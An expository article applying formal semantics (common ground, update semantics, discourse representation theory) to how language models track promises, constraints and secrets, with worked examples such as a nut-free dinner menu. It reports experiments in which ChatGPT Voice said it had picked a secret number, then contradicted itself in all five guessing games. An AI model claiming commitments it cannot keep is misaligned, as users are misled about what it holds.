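# What formal semantics predicts about how language models track commitments and promises

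## What a conversational record is, and what a language model has in its place

Formal semantics studies linguistic meaning with the tools of logic and set theory. Since the 1970s, many of its theories have described a conversation in terms of a record that the participants maintain together. Each utterance changes the record, for example by adding something that everyone now takes for granted, introducing a thing that a later pronoun can refer to, or putting someone under an obligation. "Conversational record" is a general name for whatever utterances change in a given theory, which may be a single set of possibilities or something with several parts.

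Semanticists built these theories to explain human language, but chat assistants now take part in conversations too. Each assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. If the model tracks what the user has asked for and what the assistant has committed to doing, its replies should change from turn to turn in ways the theories predict.

### Possible worlds and common ground

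A possible world is a way things might be that settles every question of fact. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty and Barney, who agree that it will stay dry today but have not yet agreed whether it will be warm enough to swim. The worlds compatible with what they agree on make up the context set. All of these worlds are dry, but some are warm and others are cold. When Betty reports a forecast of 24 degrees and Barney believes her, the cold worlds drop out of the set. In general, an assertion narrows the context set in this way.

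The common ground is what the participants in a conversation mutually accept for its purposes. Suppose Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she will be in town, but this is not common ground between them, because neither knows that the other knows. It would have been if she had sent one message to both. People need common ground to do anything together. In an example from Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, two tennis players have to assume that they share the rules of the game.

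*Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002) gives an influential definition. A proposition is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, and believing it is only the simplest reason. For example, Alice remarks at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but the drink doesn't matter to the conversation, so he doesn't correct her. It is now common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it.

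Acceptance, in the sense of treating something as true, suits a language model fairly well because we can look for it in the model's replies without first deciding whether the model has beliefs. The layers of beliefs about what others accept are harder to apply to a model. On a normative view, common ground consists instead of commitments that people have towards one another. A liar is committed to what they say just as an honest speaker is, whatever either of them believes. This view seems a better starting point for a language model because the commitments follow from what the participants have said to each other.

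### Assertions, directives and promises

A speech act is what someone does in saying something. An assertion puts a proposition forward as true. A directive (an order, a request, an instruction) is an attempt to get the addressee to act. In a promise, the speaker takes on an obligation to another person to do something later. The wording often leaves open which of these a speaker has performed. Someone who says "There will be no nuts in it" may be reporting a fact about a menu or giving a guarantee.

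A set of possible worlds alone cannot distinguish speech acts such as promises and predictions. Suppose Barney promises Betty to mow the lawn, and the only effect is to remove the worlds in which he fails to mow it. A prediction that he will mow it would have the same effect, and nothing in the remaining set of worlds shows that he owes Betty anything. Theorists have responded by adding separate components to the record. For directives, the linguist Paul Portner introduced the To-Do List, a list of actions that a participant is publicly expected to carry out. For promises, many normative theories use the three-place relation C*xy*(*p*), which means that *x* is committed to *y* to the content *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that additions like the To-Do List are ad hoc, because they make no essential use of the possible worlds underneath. This is a fair objection to them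 as explanations, but it matters less for testing a model, since separate components yield separate predictions.

A promise also commits the speaker to more than the promised act. If Fred has promised Wilma that he will mow the lawn, he is committed both to mowing it and to not saying or implying that he won't. An assistant that has promised a nut-free menu can therefore violate its commitments by putting almond cake on the menu or by mentioning that the dessert may well contain almonds.

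### Meaning as an instruction to change the record

Dynamic semantics explains a sentence's meaning by the change the sentence makes to a context, whereas the older view explains it by how the world must be for the sentence to be true. In the usual notation, c[φ] is the result of updating a record c with the sentence φ, and a text is a chain of such updates, c[φ₁][φ₂] and so on.

Several people arrived at this idea in different ways. In the 1970s, Robert Stalnaker kept ordinary truth conditions for sentences and described assertion as removing possibilities from the context set. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared a conversation to a baseball game, with a score that changes by rule and determines which moves are correct. In Hans Kamp's 1981 theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007), a hearer builds a mental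 representation and each new sentence adds to it. Irene Heim independently developed a very similar theory in 1982. *Arguing About Dynamic Meaning* (2020) recounts that she assigned each sentence a function from "files" of information to new files. Veltman, in *Defaults in Update Semantics*, explicitly departed from defining meaning by truth conditions, holding that you know what a sentence means if you know how it changes the information of anyone who accepts it.

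The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) stresses that the dynamic view generalises the older truth-conditional one, since one can still recover truth conditions from dynamic meanings.

### A dinner for six

A user asks a chat assistant for a dinner menu for six people, without nuts and for under 100 euros. The assistant answers that it will keep every dish nut-free and give the total cost at the end of each menu. After several turns of menus and substitutions, the user writes that the budget no longer matters.

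No single theory has all the compartments below. Pooled, they give the following record.

| Part of the record | After the request | After the assistant's answer | After the user drops the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground (what both accept) | The user is giving a dinner for six and wants a menu | Also: the assistant has taken on the job | Also: whatever the two have settled since, and that the budget is off |
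| Discourse referents (things a pronoun can pick up) | The dinner, the six diners, the menu, the budget | The same | Also: the menus and dishes mentioned since |
| Commitment stores (what each has vouched for) | User: that there is a dinner for six | No new claims of fact | Assistant: that each menu costs the total given for it |
| The Table (proposals that await an answer) | The request | The assistant's offer, until the user lets it stand | Any dish the user has not yet taken up |
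| The assistant's To-Do List | Write a menu | Write a menu | Carry on with the menu |
| Constraints (the user's standing requirements) | Six people, no nuts, under 100 euros | The same | Six people, no nuts |
| Promises to the user | None | Every dish nut-free; total cost after each menu | Both still stand |

The conversation calls for menus that exclude nuts, stay within a budget and give the total cost, but these conditions differ in standing. The exclusion of nuts has two entries, because the user required it and the assistant then promised it. The budget is only a constraint, because the assistant never promised to stay under 100 euros. Giving the total cost is only a promise, because the user never asked for it. Dropping the budget removes one constraint. The promise to state the cost probably no longer serves a purpose by then, and a theory has to specify whether it lapses. The entries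 above follow the stricter rule that a promise stands until the person to whom it is owed cancels it.

### The transcript

A chat model keeps nothing like this from one turn to the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so every request must contain the full history of the conversation, including the model's own earlier replies, unchanged. When the user drops the budget, the model receives the entire exchange again, and by default nothing else carries over. In a trial feature, Anthropic stores the conversation on its side and developers send only the new messages; the thread expires five minutes after the last request. This changes who stores the text, but the model still works from it. Some systems, however, carry the model's reasoning over between turns, write notes to a memory store that later conversations can draw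 on, or give the model tools such as files and calendars whose contents outlast the exchange.

Unlike a record, a transcript only grows. When a user withdraws the condition "under 100 euros", those words stay in the transcript and the withdrawal is added further down. At every turn, the model has to infer from the whole text what is still in force. *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (Khebour, Lai and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the difference between a transcript and a record. Three people are working out the weights of coloured blocks with a balance scale. One says that the red and blue blocks look fairly equal, and another answers "yeah, I suppose". The first speaker then says that both weigh 10 grams, and the reply is "wait, let's see". The two claims look alike in the transcript, but the paper's record lists the equality as an accepted fact and the figure of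 10 grams only as evidence.

The assistant's lines in a transcript need not have come from the model either. Anthropic's documentation allows developers to write them by hand. A developer could insert the nut-free promise into the history, and a model that had never produced it would find it there under the assistant's name. If commitments belong to the participant in the conversation, the assistant is bound by it. If a promise needs an intention behind it, there was none. (The lack of anything behind the transcript also means that a model without private state cannot hold a secret.)

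Whether a language model with a transcript has a record depends on what makes the score of a conversation what it is. Lewis considered this question for games and conversations. On one view, the score is whatever the rules yield when applied to the history of play. The dinner conversation then has a record as soon as someone has the transcript and the rules, and so does a model that ignores both. On another view, the score is whatever the scoreboard shows, even if the scoreboard is in the umpire's head. Lewis found trouble with both views for conversation, because the rules are probably too incomplete to fix a unique score and it is hard to identify the mental scoreboards without going in a circle. He leaned towards a middle way, which assumes that something in the participants varies with the history as the score should, and takes the score to be whatever that something registers. On this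 view, a language model has a record to the extent that something in it changes with the conversation in the way the rules require, which is an empirical question.

Engineers can also build the scoreboard themselves. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) cites studies in which models that handle text and images failed to retain agreed names for objects across turns. Bingham's program therefore keeps the names in three explicit sets: settled, under negotiation and ruled out. A description that fits exactly one picture settles a name, and one that fits several leaves the name under negotiation. The program only interprets what people say, and the agreements it tracks are about what to call abstract shapes, so it doesn't record what anyone has undertaken to do.

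### From idealised speakers to predictions about a model

A model can show that it tracks an entry in three ways. It can restate the entry by listing the requirements when the user asks for them. It can use the entry to judge a suggestion, such as by objecting that baklava contains nuts when the user suggests it. Or it can act on the entry by writing menus without nuts. A model may succeed at one of these and fail at another. Restating a requirement is weak evidence of tracking when the model can copy it from the transcript. It is stronger evidence once the user has dropped the budget, because copying then gives the wrong answer. Nut-free menus are also weak evidence unless we know how often the model uses nuts when nobody has forbidden them, since plenty of dinner menus contain no nuts anyway.

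Getting from a theory to a test takes some further choices. The general framework of dynamic semantics makes no empirical predictions, as its entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says outright; only specific versions do. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, took one specific rule, that a pronoun in a new sentence cannot refer back to something introduced under "every". "He dreamed of the harvest" is fine after "A farmer worked in the field" and odd after "Every farmer worked in the field". They turned oddness into a number by way of the probability that a model gives to the words, which makes this a test of judging, and they had 104 people choose between sentences of the same kinds. The human choices turned out to matter. After "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", the theory rules out a continuation about the donkey such as "He also feeds it",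 and the models' probabilities went the theory's way. People preferred that continuation after the conditional. So a model can fit a theory better than the speakers whom the theory is about, and a human baseline is needed to notice it. (The models were small or old, partly because the interface to newer ones from OpenAI did not give out probabilities.)

Stalnaker's logic idealises people as believing everything that follows from their beliefs, so anyone who believes anything also believes Pythagoras's theorem. Under this idealisation, a record that contains "no nuts" also rules out marzipan, because marzipan contains almonds. If a model puts marzipan on the menu, it may have lost the constraint or failed to make the inference, and the theory doesn't distinguish between the two. An experimenter has to test separately whether the model correctly answers questions about what marzipan contains.

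The rules are also norms. Veltman says explicitly that someone whose information already includes φ has to accept φ, and that a person who refuses is breaking the conventions of the language. A model that breaks these conventions does not refute the theory. Predicting what a model will do requires an extra premise, and an experiment on the model tests that premise. One such premise is that training on text by people who mostly follow the conventions has produced a program whose output follows them too.

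The correct record is not always obvious, either. Khebour and colleagues report that when two annotators marked what the groups in the block-weighing task had stated, doubted and accepted, their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In such material, a model's answer may be defensible even if it differs from the answer key. Simple examples like the dinner avoid most of this problem.

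The most direct test of the theories compares two transcripts that differ in a single utterance, so that their records differ in a single entry. If one version of the dinner conversation includes the message that drops the budget and the other omits it, a menu for 140 euros should be acceptable in one version but not the other, whether the model has to restate the terms, assess someone else's menu or write its own. Much of the research on language models has measured something related, such as how often replies obey instructions over a long conversation, and bears on the theories only indirectly.

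## How assertions narrow the set of open possibilities

An assertion narrows the context set c only if the other participants accept it. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker describes an assertion as a proposal to exclude the worlds in which it is false. If the others accept φ, the updated set c[φ] contains exactly the worlds in c where φ is true.

Suppose the user and the assistant have settled nothing about the soup for the dinner, so the context set includes some worlds where it is vegetarian and others where it contains meat. When the assistant says that the soup is vegetarian and the user accepts this, the update removes the worlds where it contains meat. If the assistant later says that the soup needs a litre of chicken stock, this is true in none of the remaining worlds, so the update leaves the context set empty.

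Stalnaker also held, in a 1978 principle quoted in Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion*, that a speaker can sensibly assert a proposition only if it is true in some but not all of the worlds in the context set. Asserting a proposition that is true in all of them is pointless because it removes none, while asserting one that is true in none removes them all and leaves the participants no possibilities to choose between.

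The participants also have to agree on which proposition the speaker has expressed. In one of Stalnaker's examples, a policeman stops a driver whose licence requires glasses. The driver says "I've got contacts", and the policeman answers that he doesn't care who the driver knows, so the two have ruled out different worlds. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is a harder case. Both names refer to Venus, so on a standard view the sentence is true in every world and should rule out none, yet people can learn something from it. Stalnaker solves this by letting the worlds differ in what the words mean. A hearer then rules out the worlds where people use the two names for different bodies, because the sentence as they use it is false.

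### "Might" as a test

Veltman's update semantics extends the rule to sentences with "might". The sets of worlds in Veltman represent what one person takes themselves to know, but the same clauses work for a context set:

- For a simple sentence p, c[p] is the set of worlds in c where p is true.
- For negation, c[not φ] is what remains of c after taking away c[φ].
- For conjunction, c[φ and ψ] is the set of worlds that are in both c[φ] and c[ψ].
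- For "might", c[might φ] is c itself if c[φ] contains at least one world, and the empty set if it contains none.

The clause for "might φ" tests the set of open worlds as a whole instead of sorting the worlds one by one, because whether it might be raining depends on what someone knows, not on the weather. The hearer checks whether φ is still open and then agrees or disagrees.

Take a context set with two worlds, one rainy and one dry. Someone says "It might be raining" and then "It is not raining".

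1. Updating with "It is raining" would leave the rainy world, so the test succeeds and both worlds stay.
2. "It is not raining" takes away the rainy world and leaves the dry one.

The set still has a member. Now reverse the order.

1. "It is not raining" leaves the dry world.
2. Updating this set with "It is raining" would leave nothing, so the test fails and the result is the empty set.

Veltman calls a sequence of sentences consistent if at least one starting set of worlds leads to a non-empty set. "It might be raining; it is not raining" is consistent by this definition. The reverse order is not, because "It is not raining" removes every world where it is raining, and "It might be raining" requires at least one to remain. Veltman's own example is a knock at the door. "Maybe it's John... It's Mary" is normal, because facts often overrule expectations, but adding "Maybe it's John" at the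 end makes it silly.

In Veltman's system, this asymmetry arises only in sequences of sentences. Veltman's "and" intersects two sets, which gives the same result in either order, and "might" can't appear inside a conjunction. Later theorists replaced this rule for "and" with c[φ and ψ] = c[φ][ψ], which updates with the left half first, so the order effect also appears in single sentences such as "It might be raining and it isn't". Without "might", order makes no difference, because each sentence has a fixed content and an update keeps the worlds that fit it.

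Dekker notes in *There is something about might* that on this account, where a successful test changes nothing, "it might be raining" seems to add nothing to the common ground. It is then unclear why anyone would say it. Zhang proposes in *Discourse consistency and dynamic modals in commitment space semantics* that the utterance restricts how the conversation can continue. The speaker is committed to keeping rain open as a possibility, at least until they take the claim back. The current set of possibilities stays the same, but continuations that settle that it is not raining are no longer allowed. On this proposal, "it might be raining" and "it is not raining" clash in either order.

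### Do speakers notice the order?

In *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals*, Holliday and Mandelkern (2022) mark sentences like "It's raining, but it might not be" and "It might be raining, but it isn't" as bad, whether the "might" clause comes second or first. They find it hard to think of circumstances in which anyone could assert either sentence, but they concede that their view about the order of the clauses is somewhat controversial.

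"It's raining and it might not be" seems to be odd because of what "might" means, and not just because nobody is in a position to assert it. "It's raining and I don't know it" is odd only because nobody can assert it, although it is often true. *Dynamic semantics for epistemic modality* (Mandelkern 2025) sets out a test that the philosopher Seth Yalcin devised in 2007 to separate the two explanations. The test uses "suppose", since supposing something doesn't require being able to assert it. "Suppose that it's raining and I don't know it's raining" is a clear request, but "Suppose it's raining and it might not be" is baffling. The same contrast appears after "if", under "believes" and in "either... or" sentences. Another work by Mandelkern reverses the order, and "Suppose it might be raining but it isn't raining" is just as bad.

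Dynamic semantics has a second notion, coherence, that fits these judgements better. *Veltman's Epistemic modals*, a note that questions whether the order effect has important empirical implications, calls a sequence coherent if it leaves some non-empty context unchanged. No such context exists for "It might be raining; it is not raining", because the context must contain a rainy world to pass the "might" test, and the second sentence would then remove that world. The same conflict arises in reverse, so neither order is coherent. Consistency then suits a speaker who learns something between two remarks, as with the knock at the door, while coherence suits one who makes both claims together.

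Coherence doesn't rule out every bad sentence. Zhang discusses an "or" sentence whose first half is "It might be raining and it is not raining" and whose second half is the reverse, that it might be dry and is raining. With Veltman's clause for "or", which pools the results of the two halves, the first half keeps the dry worlds and the second keeps the rainy ones. Together they restore the original set, so the sentence counts as coherent even though it is nonsense. Holliday and Mandelkern respond by changing the logic so that "p, but it might be that not p" is a contradiction. They object that the standard dynamic system with sequential "and" gives up too much, including the law that a sentence and its negation cannot both hold.

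In Yalcin's own theory, the order of sentences makes no difference. *Modal Logic via Global Consequence* (Wen, 2019) presents the theory as one where a sentence is true or false relative to a world and a set of worlds representing a body of information. "It must be raining" is true if it is raining in every world in the set. A set accepts a sentence if the sentence is true at each of its worlds. No non-empty set can accept both "it is raining" and "it might not be raining", whichever comes first.

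If a language model treats both orders as equally bad, its behaviour therefore conflicts with the sequential theory but fits Yalcin's, and it may well match that of English speakers. Marking the model down for lacking the asymmetry would be a mistake. Holliday and Mandelkern rely on their own judgements of the sentences, not an experiment, so a fair test of a model on "might" would first require measuring how people react to each order, with and without a pause in which the speaker could have learned something.

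### Counting the worlds in a guessing game

These theories make the same prediction about assertions without "might". If a model keeps track of what it has asserted, each new assertion must leave at least one world open, so c[φ₁]...[φₙ] must not be empty. This is hard to check in ordinary conversation because nobody can list the worlds. A speaker who says something incompatible with an earlier remark may also be correcting a mistake, and Veltman deliberately leaves revision out of his clauses.

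*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) uses a game that avoids both problems. In Bulls-and-Cows, a host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and no leading zero, and a player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host gives the number of correct digits in the right place, marked with a plus sign, and the number of correct digits in the wrong place, marked with a minus sign. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 gets +4 and the guess 45987 gets −2.

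A small version of the guessing game shows how answers work as assertions. If the secret is two different digits from 1 to 3, it could be 12, 13, 21, 23, 31 or 32. The player guesses 12 and the host answers −1, meaning that one digit is correct but in the wrong place. Only 23 and 31 fit that answer. The player then guesses 23. The host answers +2 if the secret is 23 and −1 if it is 31. Any other answer would rule out every secret. Each possible secret represents a world, and the secrets that fit every answer so far form a context set whose members we can count.

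The full game starts with 27,216 possible secrets (9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6). Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated 400 games between a host who had a secret number and a player who always guessed a number that fitted the answers so far. The median number of secrets still possible was 3,864 after the first answer, then 542, 53.5, 5 and, by the fifth turn, 1. A host with no number can get the early answers right by luck because so many secrets remain, but by the middle of the game the earlier answers have ruled out nearly every reply.

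They also simulated hosts that had no number. One ignored the history and gave each guess an answer that would have been plausible on its own. It had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five and all of them by the seventh. Another respected the history on 95% of turns and ignored it on the rest, and it still contradicted itself in 12% of games. A six-turn game has about a one in four chance of at least one lapse (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26), so many lapses must have been consistent with the earlier answers by chance. When a lapse was inconsistent with them, later answers couldn't remove the contradiction, because answers can only rule out more numbers. A host that respected the history on 90% of turns contradicted itself in 24% of games, and one that did so on 80% of turns contradicted itself in 41%.

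On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken assistant. A web page read each guess aloud, and after each answer it calculated which numbers still fitted all the answers so far and drew the next guess from them. At the start of each game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, but it contradicted itself in all five.

| Game | Numbers that still fitted after each answer | Answer that left none | Answers that would have fitted | Number that ChatGPT gave at the end |
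|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,864; 186; 3; 0 | +1 −3 | +5, +2 −3 or +1 −2 | 12450, contradicting all 8 answers |
| 2 | 3,864; 186; 18; 2; 0 | +1 −2 | +5 or +3 −2 | 46780, contradicting 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 7,020; 1,082; 220; 30; 0 | +1 −3 | Ten answers, including +5 | 63751, contradicting 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 6,864; 810; 167; 20; 2; 1; 0 | +2 | Only +5 | 34785, contradicting 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 1,272; 159; 20; 5; 2; 0 | +1 −3 | +5 or +1 −4 | None; it said it had forgotten |

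In the fourth game, ChatGPT's first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. The player guessed that number, and ChatGPT contradicted itself by answering +2. The player guessed only numbers that fitted the earlier answers, so ChatGPT could consistently have answered "+5, you win" at every turn up to the contradiction, but it never did. In the fifth game it answered +1 −3 five times in a row, which suggests it was repeating itself instead of scoring the guesses.

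Kocakir and Ugurdag measured the same set that the theory describes, so their experiment tests the prediction directly, although they were not testing a semantic theory. The prediction failed, but the test was small and covered only one product, account, language and day. The first few answers narrowed the set about as fast as an honest host's would, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT was tracking anything, because the simulated host that ignored the history also got through two turns without a contradiction in 88% of games. When Kocakir and Ugurdag fitted their simulated hosts to the five games, the best match respected the history on only about 30% of turns, and anything up to 60% was compatible with the results.

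The games don't show what went wrong inside the model. ChatGPT may have failed to take its earlier answers into account, or it may have considered them and still scored the guess badly. A host with no number in mind has to find an answer consistent with its scores for all the previous guesses, which is fairly difficult. The theory's ideal speakers have no such difficulty, since they accept everything that follows from what they accept. The games also don't test the order effect, because the answers don't contain "might" and would leave the same secrets possible in any order.

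### Why a transcript cannot hold a secret

A person who hosts the game doesn't need to solve the puzzle, because they remember the number and compare each guess with it. A standard chat model has nowhere to keep the number secret, because the player sees whatever it writes in the transcript. The hardware stores intermediate results while the model runs, but it computes them from the text and the model's fixed weights, so they contain no record of a number the model never wrote down. If a system keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, the model could write the number there. OpenAI has not documented whether its voice product keeps reasoning between turns.

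*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about tasks in which an assistant privately chooses a secret and then answers questions by a fixed rule that depends on it. The paper defines a "public-only chat agent" as any program whose next reply depends only on the visible conversation, the new question and chance. No such agent can guarantee both that its replies follow from one fixed secret and that the conversation leaves the secret open until the rules of the task settle it.

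The miniature game illustrates the proof. The player has guessed 12, the host has answered −1, and both 23 and 31 remain possible. The player now guesses 23. A host whose secret is 23 has to answer +2, and one whose secret is 31 has to answer −1. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent, even one that randomizes, has the same probability of giving each answer in both. It therefore cannot be certain to answer +2 in the first case and −1 in the second.

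The theorem depends on the secret being chosen for this particular game. A program built to use 23 every time could answer correctly from the transcript alone, but it wouldn't be choosing a secret.

Baldelli and colleagues tested models on two tasks that involve keeping a secret. In Hangman, the model hosts and the player guesses letters. In a diagnosis exercise, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed secret and were meant to fit everything said so far. A model passed if it had not given the secret away earlier, confirmed the one it revealed and rejected the other four. They tested four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family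 and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, 50 times in each condition.

| What the model had besides the conversation | Passed in Hangman | Passed in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| A memory system that retrieves earlier material | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its own earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note that it rewrote every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

A model with no secret would sometimes pass by luck. If only five candidates remained and it picked one at random in every copy, it would pass about 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴). Most of the results for models given only the conversation are close to this rate. The retrieval systems mostly did no better, because they store what people have said in the conversation, which doesn't include the secret.

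A private note restored consistency in Hangman, usually with fewer than 100 tokens (the word-sized pieces in which models process text), while keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text. Qwen3-32B passed in 92% of Hangman games when the surrounding program made it rewrite the note at every turn, but in only 12% when it could choose when to update the note. On diagnosis, where it had a strong tendency to give away the illness, the same model stayed between 16% and 20% with every version of the compulsory note. So private memory is necessary for this kind of consistency, but a model also has to use it without revealing what it contains.

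### Consistent without being committed

The theorem allows a host to have no number and still never contradict itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe such a host, which they call a superposition host. At each turn it picks a random number from those that still fit, answers as if that were the secret, and then forgets it. In the miniature game, with 23 and 31 left, it might answer the guess 23 with +2 or −1, and either answer leaves a possible secret. Its games have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest host who picked a number at random. In 300 simulated games with each kind of host, the player averaged 5.92 guesses against both. A player cannot tell the two apart from how the games turn out, even though the superposition host's "number" depends on the answers it happens to give, down to the last ones.

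A host that hasn't chosen a number can pick its answers to prolong the game. Kocakir and Ugurdag's "evil" host always gives the answer that rules out the fewest numbers. It never contradicts itself, but the player needs 8.37 guesses on average, 41% more than against an honest host.

At any point in the same transcript, all these hosts have the same context set but differ in what they could say next. When the player guesses 23, a host who settled on 31 at the start has to answer −1, whereas a host with no number could also answer +2. A superposition host passes any consistency check on one transcript, but it may well give different numbers if asked for its number in two copies of the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues therefore needed several copies.

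The player's record also contains the host's opening statement that it has picked a number. If the player accepts this, the host has a number in every world in the context set, so if there is no number, the actual world is not in the set. Stalnaker's definition allows this, as in the example of the guest who was supposedly drinking a martini. The host's later answers narrow the set as usual. If the set never becomes empty, the host's assertions are consistent with each other, but the host may never have had a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude that an assistant with nowhere to keep a number should say so before the first guess, and could offer to be the guesser instead.

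Kocakir and Ugurdag propose having a server draw the number at random and store it where neither the player nor the model can read it. Before the first guess, the server publishes a fingerprint, a code calculated from the number and a random string. Ordinary program code scores the guesses. At the end, the server reveals the number and the string, and the player recalculates the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed the number. The answers alone could not show that the number was fixed in advance. Without the random string, a player could try all 27,216 numbers and see which one matched the fingerprint. The design guarantees consistency, but they have not yet compared ChatGPT's games with and without it.

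The context set also leaves out who said what. Zhang adapts an example in which two levers control a water gate. If only the first lever is down, the gate is open and water flows left. If only the second is down, the gate is open and water flows right. If both are down, the gate is closed. Ann can see that the first lever is down, and Bob can see that the second is. Ann writes Carl a note saying that the gate might be open and that, if it is, the water is flowing left. Bob writes him the same, but with the water flowing right. Carl can trust both notes and work out that the gate is closed. But if Ann makes all of these claims herself, she contradicts herself, because the two conditionals together imply that the gate is closed and she has also said that it might be open. A set of worlds can't represent this difference, because it doesn't record whose claim removed which worlds. Zhang explains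 the difference by what each person is committed to, which requires a separate record for each speaker, as in theories that give every participant a commitment store.

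## Discourse representation theory: which things can be referred to later

A set of possible worlds also leaves out which things the participants have mentioned. "Bill owns a car" and "Bill is a car owner" are true in the same worlds, so they narrow the context set in the same way. But "It is black" follows naturally only after "Bill owns a car". To explain the difference, the record needs a discourse referent, which is an entry for the car. Lauri Karttunen introduced the notion in 1969. Hans Kamp's discourse representation theory, from 1981, gives rules for when a sentence adds a discourse referent and which later pronouns can refer to it.

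### Boxes inside boxes

In Kamp's theory, the hearer builds a discourse representation structure, which consists of a set of discourse referents and a set of conditions on them. Linguists often draw it as a box. Written on one line, and leaving out the field, the structure for "A farmer worked in the field" is:

[x: farmer(x), worked(x)]

The referents stand before the colon and the conditions after it. The structure is true if some individual can serve as x and meet all the conditions. Suppose the next sentence is "He dreamed of the harvest". It brings its own referent v, the condition dreamed(v), and a mark showing that v needs an antecedent. The hearer merges this with the first structure and equates v with x:

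[x: farmer(x), worked(x), dreamed(x)]

"Every", "not" and "if" create further boxes inside the main one. Below, ∀x means "for every x", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if... then".

| Sentence | Structure | What a new sentence can pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Every farmer worked in the field | [ : [x: farmer(x)] (∀x) [ : worked(x)] ] | Nothing |
| The farmer didn't own a cow | [x: farmer(x), ¬[y: cow(y), owned(x, y)] ] | The farmer |
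| If John owns a donkey, he beats it | [x: John(x), [y: donkey(y), owns(x, y)] ⇒ [ : beats(x, y)] ] | John |

The last column follows from the accessibility rule. A pronoun can refer to a referent in its own box or in any box around it. A pronoun in the right-hand box of an "if" or "every" sentence can also refer to a referent in the left-hand box, which is why "he beats it" is fine. A pronoun can't refer to a referent in a box nested deeper than its own, or to one in the other half of an "or" sentence.

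The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that nobody has to stipulate this rule, because it follows from what makes the structures true. A conditional is true if every way of filling the left-hand box can be extended to fill the right-hand one. If John owns three donkeys, y stands for each of them in turn, so a later "it" has no particular donkey to refer to. A negated box is true if there is no way to fill it, so when the farmer owned no cow, y never stands for anything.

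The same definitions explain why "a" seems to change meaning between sentences. "A farmer worked" is about some farmer, while "If John owns a donkey, he beats it" is about every donkey John owns. In Kamp's theory, "a" means the same in both. It only adds a referent, and the box containing that referent determines whether the sentence gets a "some" or an "every" reading.

### A promise with a condition

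Suppose an assistant tells a user, "If you send a draft, I'll mark an error in it." With a for the assistant and u for the user, the structure is:

[a, u: [d: draft(d), sends(u, d)] ⇒ [e: error(e), in(e, d), marks(a, e)] ]

This determines what would make the promise come true. If the user sends nothing, the promise is trivially true. If the user sends three drafts, the assistant has to mark an error in each, because the conditional covers every way of filling the left-hand box. One error per draft is enough, even if a draft contains ten. A flawless draft makes the promise impossible to keep. Some sentences with "every" have a weaker reading. For example, "Every farmer who owns a tractor uses it to drive to church" requires only one tractor per farmer. If the promise allowed such a reading, marking one error in one of the three drafts would be enough. A prediction would have the same structure,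 so the record needs a separate entry to show that the assistant owes this to the user.

Once the assistant has made the promise, the main box contains only the two participants. The "it" in "It is on page two" therefore has no antecedent, whether it is meant to refer to the error or the draft. "The error is on page two" has a better chance, because a definite description can sometimes work without an antecedent. Hearers add the missing referent themselves, as they do when someone mentions "Pedro's sister" and they didn't know Pedro had one. Linguists call this accommodation. It rarely works for pronouns, possibly because "it" gives the hearer so little information about what to add. But to accommodate "the error" here, the user would have to take for granted that there is a draft with an error in it, and the user knows there is no draft yet.

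If the user then sends a draft, the draft gets a referent in the main box. The promise now requires there to be an error that the assistant marks, but the error still has no referent outside the conditional, because accessibility depends on the boxes that the sentences have built, not on what follows from them. *Intensional anaphora* (Keshet and Abney, 2024) proposes instead that a pronoun requires the description of its antecedent to fit something in every world of the context set. This explains why someone who says that there must be an animal in the shed can go on with "It's making quite a racket!", although "must" ought to create its own box. On this account, "it" should be able to refer to the error as soon as both participants take for granted that the draft contains one that the assistant will mark.

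Keshet and Abney also show that a thing's existence isn't enough for a later pronoun to refer to it. Suppose five people are running for mayor and someone hasn't seen the news. They can say "There might already be a winner", but can't continue with "She is a woman", even if they have a likely winner in mind, because in some open worlds nobody has won yet. Similarly, a draft may contain many errors without any of them being the one the assistant marks.

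The theory also predicts that if a user who has sent no draft asks, "What was the error?", an assistant that tracks accessibility should point out that there isn't one yet. If it describes an error instead, it has treated a referent from inside the conditional as if it were in the main box. The experiments below don't test this, and a failure could also come from a general tendency to accept whatever a question presupposes.

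### How "would" and "will" loosen the rule

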